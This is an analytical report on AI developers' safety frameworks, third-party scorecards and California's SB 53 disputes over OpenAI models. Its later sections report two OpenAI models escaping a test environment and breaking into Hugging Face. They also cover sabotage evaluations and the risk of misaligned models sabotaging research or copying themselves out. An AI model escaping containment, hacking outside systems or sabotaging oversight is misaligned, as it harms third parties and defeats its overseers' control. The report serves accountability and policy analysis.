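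Some of the promises may also have been impossible to keep. For the most capable models, Anthropic thinks adequate safety would probably require security at roughly "SL4", a level defined by the research organisation RAND that should stop most attacks by the best state-backed hackers. It would also require strong evidence that a model capable of deceiving its testers had not done so. A single company may be unable to do both in time. A company that must pause when its models cross a threshold also has an incentive to find that they are below it. Separating the risk assessment from the duty to pause could lead companies to assess risk more honestly.

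There is some evidence that the new risk reports are useful. Mowshowitz had doubted that they would be, but he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong. He found that the August 2026 report revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

Anthropic's main argument is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers, so one company's pause may not help. For example, if four developers each had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a more careful fifth had a 1 percent chance, the total risk would be about 8.7 percent, assuming the chances are independent. If the careful developer stopped, the total would fall to about 7.8 percent. But its safety research, example and influence on governments might have been making the others safer. If losing these raised each remaining developer's risk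 above about 2.25 percent, the total risk would be higher than before the pause.

The argument is sound if a careful company has even a modest effect on its rivals. Anthropic's policy gave no estimate of this effect, and a pause could also have the opposite effect by persuading a government to act or giving employees at other companies a reason to demand one too. Anthropic dropped the promise before anyone could see how a real pause would turn out, and it conceded that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while careless ones moved ahead, "has not yet arisen".

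Developers can sometimes delay a release despite competition. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Delaying a release is a smaller sacrifice than halting development, but OpenAI did it without waiting for its competitors.

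### OpenAI's revision and the wider retreat

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

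OpenAI announced this clause itself. It is a smaller retreat than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's requirements stay in force until a competitor releases a dangerous system. The condition about overall risk may be weak, because once one system without safeguards is available, OpenAI could argue that a second adds little risk. A third developer could then cite OpenAI's system to make the same argument.

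In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks. The 2023 framework had covered the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o medium for it. A high persuasion rating could have blocked a release under the old rules but no longer can. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It wanted the framework to cover only severe, measurable harms that would be sudden or irreversible. That is a coherent limit for a policy on catastrophes, though mass manipulation could do serious damage gradually.

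Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found a change that the company had left out of its list of revisions. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, but the revised framework no longer required this in general. A comparison of the two frameworks confirms this. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, so the old rule had protected against the weak elicitation that critics found in several companies' tests.

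By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous capabilities. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". In the same report, the institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade but asked both Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

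The finding is accurate for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it groups together quite different changes. Anthropic replaced a general commitment with two narrow ones, while OpenAI kept its requirements and added an exception.

Anthropic and OpenAI had also recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development together, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The institute noted that these offers depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The three had not said what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. Requiring others to stop too follows from Anthropic's argument about combined risk. The missing terms are harder to excuse, because a company that sincerely wants a joint pause can propose some on its own.

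### What Anthropic changed after the criticism

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times between April and July 2026 without restoring the pause commitment. The latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), repeats that Anthropic could not commit unilaterally.

In the first revision, Anthropic wrote that readers had noted two unclear passages, so it clarified one threshold and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Because the company linked the change to the comments, this counts as a documented response and an explanation. But it did not address critics' complaint that Anthropic no longer had a duty to pause, since nobody had doubted its freedom to do so.

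Later in April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. This strengthened the policy, although Anthropic did not attribute the change to any critic. The trust did not request a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should request one next time.

In July Anthropic weakened a check it had introduced only in February. It had promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version hid too much. Version 3.4 requires it to show them to only 200 people, while other staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic announced the change and explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The reason is plausible, but 200 employees chosen by management are a weaker check than everyone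 with regular clearance. In the same update Anthropic promised to tell the public, in general terms, when it had redacted something.

Anthropic's policy again covers the insiders it excluded in 2025, but not as part of a firm commitment. For models that can automate research, Anthropic now recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour.

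### New thresholds before the August risk report

Anthropic also reworded two of its capability thresholds before it published its August 2026 risk report. In February, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since May, a model has had to be able to substitute for scarce experts to meet the threshold, enabling a well-resourced team to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

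Mowshowitz thought this a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic would now overlook other ways a model could help. The concern is fair, since a model might save an expert team years of work without replacing anyone. But the new wording is stricter in another respect, because it also includes weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, while the old threshold referred only to damage "far beyond" that.

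The threshold for AI research has changed more often. In February, a model would have crossed it if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.4 counts the threshold as crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example of doubling, effective compute that normally grows ninefold in a year would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), or two years' growth in one.

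Anthropic compares the new pace with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It also specifies that AI could make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold in this second way. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, AI systems doing research could double it and only bring it back to normal. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown and the help from AI might continue to cancel out, or might suddenly stop doing so, for example if the shortage ended.

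Both of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross this threshold. For these models, an outside review is also required if the public risk report is heavily redacted.

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, five weeks before the report on Model 2, an unreleased system more capable than Anthropic's public models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described Anthropic's judgment that the AI research threshold had not yet been met. Axios reported that the company admitted it was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. There is no evidence that the February wording would have led to a different result. But Anthropic changed the definition shortly before applying it to its most capable model,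 which gives outsiders less reason to trust its judgment.

Mowshowitz expects this pattern to continue. He thinks that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or another leading company will change the threshold or find some way around it. He also expects the companies to be careful with an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below the threshold. In his view, a framework shows how a company thinks but does not bind it. He considered Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent release decisions good, but still wanted the companies to make real sacrifices before changing a rule in response to a particular model.

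## Scorecards that grade safety frameworks

Several organisations check companies against a fixed list of criteria and publish a score or grade for each company, which makes it easy to compare them without following every revision. But a grade depends on what the raters counted, how they weighted it and whether they looked beyond the company's own statements.

### The first assessments and MIRI's objection

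The first comparisons date from late 2023. Leading developers submitted their safety policies before the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park that November. Academics at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence then checked six companies' policies against the British government's guidance on good practice. The government had published that guidance on October 27, days before the summit, so a gap meant that a company lacked a recommended practice, not that it had broken a promise.

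That autumn, Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, argued that scaling policies like Anthropic's fell short of ordinary risk management. In an industry such as nuclear power, a company or its regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, counting both the likelihood and severity of an accident, and then works out which safeguards would keep the risk below that level. He said AI developers had skipped the first step and started with lists of dangerous abilities and matching safeguards.

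In 2025 Collman, Rogero and Brewer took this argument further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligent AI, but spoke only for themselves. They looked in five companies' frameworks for estimates of how likely the company was to overlook a danger, miss it in testing or lack an adequate safeguard, and of how much risk would remain. None of the companies gave such figures. Google DeepMind came closest by promising to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities "where appropriate".

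Small failure rates at each step compound quickly. If a company identifies 90 percent of the dangers, its tests catch 90 percent of those, and its safeguards work 90 percent of the time, it contains only about 73 percent of the dangers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The critics found an apparent contradiction in Anthropic's March 2025 policy. Anthropic promised a "compelling case" that it was not overlooking any threat that posed substantial risk, yet it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand them well enough. But Anthropic made the promise separately for each capability threshold, so it may have meant only the kind of threat each threshold covers.

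Anyone who reads the documents can confirm that the estimates are missing. It is less clear that the companies are unreasonably confident, since a company may also leave out a number because it is unsure. Collman and colleagues reply that a risk assessment should quantify uncertainty too, even with a guess, so that others can criticise the number. They also suspect that companies avoid honest estimates because these would make continued development look reckless. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence.

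### How SaferAI calculates a score

SaferAI turned Campos's argument into a scoring system. When it published the resulting ratings in July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even companies that advertise their concern for safety were far from having strong practices. A 2026 version of the study covers 12 companies' frameworks. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 percent and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

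SaferAI used 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four dimensions that each count for a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). A company scores 0 percent on a criterion if its framework does not mention the practice, 50 if it covers the practice adequately but with important gaps, and 100 if it could hardly do better. It can also score 10, 25, 75 or 90.

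Anthropic's score for identifying risks shows how the weights work.

| Part of the score | Weight | Anthropic's result | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering known risks | 40% | 37.5% | 15.0 |
| Searching for unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Modelling how harm could happen | 40% | 28.5% | 11.4 |
| Total | 100% | | 26.4 |

The 37.5 is the average of two criteria. Anthropic scored 50 for covering the risks researchers commonly discuss and 25 for justifying the ones it left out. The 28.5 combines 25 for publishing its risk models (40 percent weight), 21.25 for its modelling method (40 percent) and 50 for outside checks of the risk models (20 percent). The dimension counts for a quarter of the total, so it contributed about 6.6 of Anthropic's 34 points.

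Anthropic and OpenAI both scored zero on searching for unknown risks. If Anthropic had added a few paragraphs promising such a search, in enough detail to score 50 percent on that part, its total would have risen by 2.5 points, more than its lead over OpenAI.

The order of the top two also depends on the weights. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic led by 3 points on safeguards and by 14 on governance. If governance counted for 15 percent instead of 25, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first by about 33 to 32. The gap between these two and Cohere would remain under any reasonable choice of weights.

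### Thresholds and risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the amount of risk a company will accept. SaferAI's example is a less than 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. No company stated anything like this, and none scored as high as 25 percent on this part of the assessment. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI's threshold for misuse is much lower, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it does not define a tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

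Most companies were also vague about when a model needs stronger safeguards. Eight of the 12 scored 10 percent or less on numerical capability thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Nine scored zero on searching for risks nobody has listed yet. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

According to SaferAI, no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. This seems wrong about xAI, which scored zero on this criterion even though it set a measurable limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions. SaferAI may have discounted the limit because xAI did not tie it to a capability threshold.

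An earlier version of the study had very similar totals, from 8 to 35 percent with a median of 18.5, but some of the detailed scores changed more. On risk analysis, Meta led OpenAI by 30 percent to 25 in the earlier version, while OpenAI led by 28 to 27 in the later one. SaferAI says only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during its analysis, so the change probably came from rescoring the same text. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little.

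One researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored governance, then two colleagues reviewed the results. They reported little substantial disagreement. This is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between people who scored the same text separately, because people reviewing a colleague's score are more likely to agree with it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on much more than their frameworks. The fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, from July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The indicators include scores on safety benchmarks, lawsuits over harm to users, whistleblower policies, and military contracts.

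The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on each indicator from public sources and a survey of the companies. Outside experts then use the evidence to give each company a letter grade in the domains they know. The institute used six reviewers for its second edition and had seven by the fourth (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Reviewers may weight the indicators within a domain however they like. The institute converts their grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averages them within each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

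| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |

OpenAI's latest drop, from a C+ to a C, is less serious than it looks, because its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. If five reviewers graded a domain and three of them lowered a company's grade by one step, its overall score would fall by about the same amount. The Future of Life Institute printed OpenAI's grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

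xAI's drop is more substantial. It scored 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition and 0.65 seven months later, with lower grades for risk assessment, its framework and governance. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its tests, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research. xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time, so the reviewers had less evidence that might have counted in its favour.

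The choice and weighting of domains also affect the overall grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is just short of a B-, and its weakest grade was a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Without that domain, its average would be about 2.9, a clear B-. Someone who considers existential safety the most important part of a developer's work would give it more weight, which would lower Anthropic's grade. Neither choice is wrong, but a single letter grade doesn't show how much the result depends on it.

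The institute keeps individual grades confidential. That may help reviewers be frank, but outsiders cannot tell whether a C came from general agreement or from an average of As and Fs.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments they signed between July 2023 and July 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them.

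OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, ahead of Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. The average was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13.3. These scores are much higher than SaferAI's because a company could earn a full point for a constructive step, while SaferAI required detailed and well-justified commitments.

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Anthropic met 24. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6 percent). Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random, each saying yes about 53 percent of the time, would agree on about half. The researchers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so a one-indicator lead does not show that OpenAI kept its promises better than Anthropic.

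A score of zero can also mean that a company disclosed nothing, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero, although a company with excellent security might have good reasons not to describe it. Watermarking had the opposite problem, with an average of 92 percent partly because companies that make no audio or images met the commitment automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

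### Do the raters agree?

The table compares the three scorecards for the companies that critics discuss most. The "Index" columns are from July 2026.

| Company | SaferAI | Wang and colleagues | Index, frameworks only | Index, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google | 20% | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | D | F |

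The three scorecards rank companies in nearly the same order. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places, and xAI comes last wherever it appears. This is some evidence that the raters are measuring something real, but they are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied underlying evidence, though the institute's own reviewers decide the grades. All three scorecards also rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to do well on each.

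The scorecards agree less about lower-ranked companies. Microsoft scored 73 percent on the White House commitments, not far behind Google, but only 18 percent in SaferAI's study. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third in that study with 24 percent, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. It was the only company with a dedicated risk committee of managers, and it promised annual outside audits. SaferAI suggests that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

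### Text and conduct

SaferAI scores companies only on what they have written in their frameworks. Its 2024 ratings also covered system cards and research papers, but it dropped these, reasoning that a framework is a lasting commitment and that large companies publish more papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower under the new method. The change of method may explain part of the drop, so the lower scores alone do not show that either company had become less careful.

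A company can therefore score well on a practice that outsiders have never seen it follow. xAI scored 58 percent for risk culture, second only to Anthropic, because its framework promised to protect whistleblowers and acknowledged the dangers of AI. But the Index gave xAI an F for governance in 2026 and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Amazon scored highest for security measures, at 74 percent, after describing its encryption and other protections over nearly three pages. Those protections may be excellent, but SaferAI did not inspect them.

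SaferAI acknowledges this limit, noting that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card despite having promised to share its test results. It argues that a written commitment is a starting point, because nobody can hold a company to a practice it never promised. That is a good reason to grade the text, as long as readers do not treat the grade as a measure of safety.

The Index looks at conduct more directly. Its reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, although they thought parts of its whistleblower policy were reasonable. But the institute cannot check most of what companies tell it, and it admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The evidence in all these scorecards also goes out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues credited only Anthropic with a programme against insider threats at the end of 2024. Less than five months later, Anthropic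 narrowed the range of insiders it promised to protect its models from.

### Are the standards of aviation and nuclear power fair?

SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Collman and colleagues make the same comparison. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt. They concede that a new industry usually takes decades to develop good risk management, and that drivers went without three-point seat belts for more than fifty years. But they think society could tolerate the wait for seat belts because a car crash can kill only a limited number of people.

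AI developers have a reasonable defence. Aviation engineers can learn from a long record of flights and crashes, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. A developer that published a figure of 0.3 percent might only be making a guess look precise. Anthropic's original policy illustrates the problem, since the company promised a sixfold safety margin that it later said nobody knew how to measure.

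This defence applies better to estimates of risk than to tolerances. A tolerance is the amount of danger a company is willing to impose on other people, and the company can set it before it can measure the danger accurately. Even a rough statement, such as "we will not release a model if our experts put the chance of a mass-casualty attack above 1 in 1,000 a year", would give the company a limit to follow that outsiders could criticise.

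The defence is even weaker for governance, because internal audits and risk committees do not depend on new science, and banks have used them for decades. SaferAI calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 75 percent for governance, against a median of 20, but only 39 percent for risk analysis, against a median of 17. The standards are therefore demanding but fair for governance, and partly out of reach for risk analysis. SaferAI itself says that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

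### The raters' own positions

Campos had argued that the frameworks were poor risk management well before his organisation, SaferAI, graded them on that basis, so the ratings are not independent confirmation of his argument. The scores may still be right, and a company can challenge each one because SaferAI publishes its reasons for them.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Index's ten indicators for information sharing include endorsing that statement and answering the institute's own survey. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, endorsing the statement would add up to 0.07 points to a company's overall score, and Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-. A company can be open about its risks and still oppose a ban, so the indicator does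 not belong under information sharing.

Reviewers' opinions also shape the recommendations. One reviewer argued that developers rely too much on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". The institute then advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. The new indicator for military use also involves a value judgement. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautioned that military use alone is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

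These views probably affect how high the grades are more than how the companies rank. The MIRI critique is the clearest example. It predicts disaster from superintelligence under any current plan, and on that view any company trying to build it would be unlikely to pass.

### Did companies act on the recommendations?

In the ten weeks after SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, xAI and Google DeepMind released new frameworks that weakened their promises in several places. xAI had committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that could review its decisions, but in September it replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". It also removed the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace of progress from its threshold for AI research.

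xAI's total fell from 18 percent in July to 16 in the later study, while Google DeepMind's stayed at 20. Google DeepMind had strengthened other parts, for example by covering manipulation. SaferAI found no clear explanation for the weaker wording and noted that either company's internal practice might have stayed the same or improved. Still, these revisions are poor evidence that low scores push companies towards firmer promises.

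Ratings have not obviously led other companies to publish frameworks either. SaferAI graded 12 companies in 2025, and METR listed the same 12 that December. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral still had not published a framework when the Index came out in July 2026, although Z.ai had indicated earlier that it was developing a plan for existential risk. Mistral signed the European code of practice, so it may have given regulators a framework that is not public.

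Where companies did improve, the law often explains it better than the scorecards do. The Index credits five companies with publishing fuller frameworks but notes that they did so as American and European deadlines approached. GovAI points out that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all build on such frameworks, so a company would have had to work on one whatever grade it received. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblower policies, which the institute recommends, but SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees a way to report dangers anonymously.

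In February 2026, Anthropic introduced risk reports with rules for outside review, which partly deliver what both SaferAI and the MIRI critics wanted. Anthropic did not attribute the reports to either group, and SB 53 already required summaries of risk assessments. This counts as changed practice on the response scale, but there is little evidence of who caused the change.

The clearest documented responses to the raters are the answers that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai gave to the 2026 questionnaire, which the institute published. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that outsiders had finished testing a model only after a period of broad use inside the company. These answers explain the companies' practices but do not correct them. Anthropic has not followed the main recommendation made to it, which was to restore its promise to pause.

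Most of the raters' factual findings count as confirmed, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a risk tolerance or names a risk committee. The missing tolerances matter because without one, nobody can tell whether a company accepted more risk than it meant to. The overall grades are judgements, and no company appears to have publicly linked a change in its framework to a grade.

Scorecards may have more influence through campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's 2024 study of an older index that grades technology companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed the index's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. An AI scorecard could help campaigners in the same way even if no developer changed a policy to improve its grade.

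A company that replaces "meaningful uplift" with a numerical limit would probably score higher with SaferAI and the Index. But under SB 53, California's Attorney General could more easily prove that the company had broken that commitment, so its lawyers may prefer the vaguer wording.

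## OpenAI and the duty to follow its own framework, 2026

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had earlier tracked the Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. It said OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. By mid-September the group was alleging at least three violations that year. OpenAI said it was complying with the law. California sued the company in November, but SB 53 is not among the statutes named on the first page of the complaint.

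### What the law requires and who enforces it

SB 53 lets developers write most of their own rules, but a framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk". The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

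- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded human control.

The definition covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so a company cannot ignore a danger just because only its own staff have the model.

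A company must follow its framework and must not mislead the public about whether it does. It also generally has 15 days to tell state regulators if unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control of one, causes injury or damage, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. It has 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The Midas Project can publish an accusation against OpenAI but cannot sue it under SB 53, because only California's Attorney General can do so, for up to $1 million per violation.

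Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, call California's approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check. It still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

That decision will affect how much the Attorney General can enforce. If a company promised only "appropriate" testing, for example, the state would have to prove that the company's tests were inappropriate, and the company's experts would dispute that.

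### February: the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). A High model removes bottlenecks that limit hackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. It completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, up from 8 for its predecessor.

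Under its Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in 2025, OpenAI has several duties when it rates a model High in cybersecurity. The disputed duty concerns what *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) calls "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. If OpenAI's staff use such a model widely and it is also good at hacking, it might sabotage research or copy itself to an outside computer.

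The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it did not have to, because the framework requires them only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. In a system card note, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High model needed the safeguards. It said it had "recently realized" this and would clarify the wording in future versions.

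| Hacking ability | Long-range autonomy | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Present | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| High | Absent | Safeguards required | Not required |
| High | Nobody can measure it well | Safeguards required | Unclear |

GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in the last row.

The critics argue that OpenAI broke its framework and came close to admitting it. OpenAI had treated the model as High and was using it internally. It monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard tools but reviewed the activity only afterwards. OpenAI wrote that this could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy the kind of formal safeguards report it would need for internal deployment. The High rating was precautionary, but OpenAI applied its other High safeguards because of it, so the company could not easily argue that the rating did not trigger the duty.

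OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale. A model that can break into a server but loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to manage a long campaign of sabotage. But this excuses OpenAI only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for that. It relied on its experts' judgement and on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. It gave no proxy scores or pass mark when it discussed the issue.

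The rest of the card has evidence for both sides. The model solved none of the realistic, multi-stage hacking scenarios set by the security firm Irregular, which supports OpenAI. But OpenAI wrote that tests on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process).

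OpenAI was also more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It assumed the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it yet. With equal caution about autonomy, OpenAI would have owed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. The Midas Project made a similar point, arguing that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy when the model's weaker predecessor already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

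When Apollo Research told GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage other models, the model's best score in ten attempts averaged 0.88 out of 1. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.75, and human specialists also scored lower. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model being unable to do harm. But Apollo also found little deceptive behaviour, and its sabotage tasks were short, so the result does not show that the model could hide a long operation from OpenAI's staff.

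The critics seem to have the better reading of the clause. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and OpenAI accepted that a reader could interpret it as the critics do. OpenAI therefore probably departed from its framework as written. Whether that broke SB 53 is a legal question. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

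SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, so OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem by adding the autonomy condition to its framework before releasing the model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

Fortune revised its story on February 10 but kept the allegation. It changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, moved up the company's statement that it was complying with the law, and explained that the note in the system card was meant to clarify ambiguous wording.

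OpenAI conceded that the wording was unclear and that its internal monitoring fell short of a full safeguard, which confirms two parts of the criticism. Whether OpenAI violated its framework remains a matter of judgement. The problem mattered because the critics' reading would have required OpenAI to improve its safeguards before using the model widely inside the company. On the response scale, OpenAI's reply counts as explaining its position and disputing the charge. Its plan to reword the clause would count as rewriting the rule to fit the practice, but OpenAI had announced that plan in the system card, so it was not reacting to the Midas Project.

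### July: had OpenAI's models reached "Critical"?

In July two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. Critics asked whether the models had crossed the "Critical" threshold, the level above High. OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

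This dispute was mainly about a voluntary promise. OpenAI had published a separate framework in May to meet its duties under SB 53, and by July Nolan was calling the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

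Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had reached the Critical threshold, but that this was open to dispute because the flaws they had used might not have been severe enough to satisfy "all severity levels". Calvin also thought the models appeared to have reached it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

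A single incident can hardly show that a model meets the first definition, which requires success against many systems. The second fits better, but it applies only if the attack was new and the target was well defended. California's lawyers later described OpenAI's test environment as "flawed and exploitable". If they are right, the escape is better evidence of weak precautions at OpenAI than of the models' skill.

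OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

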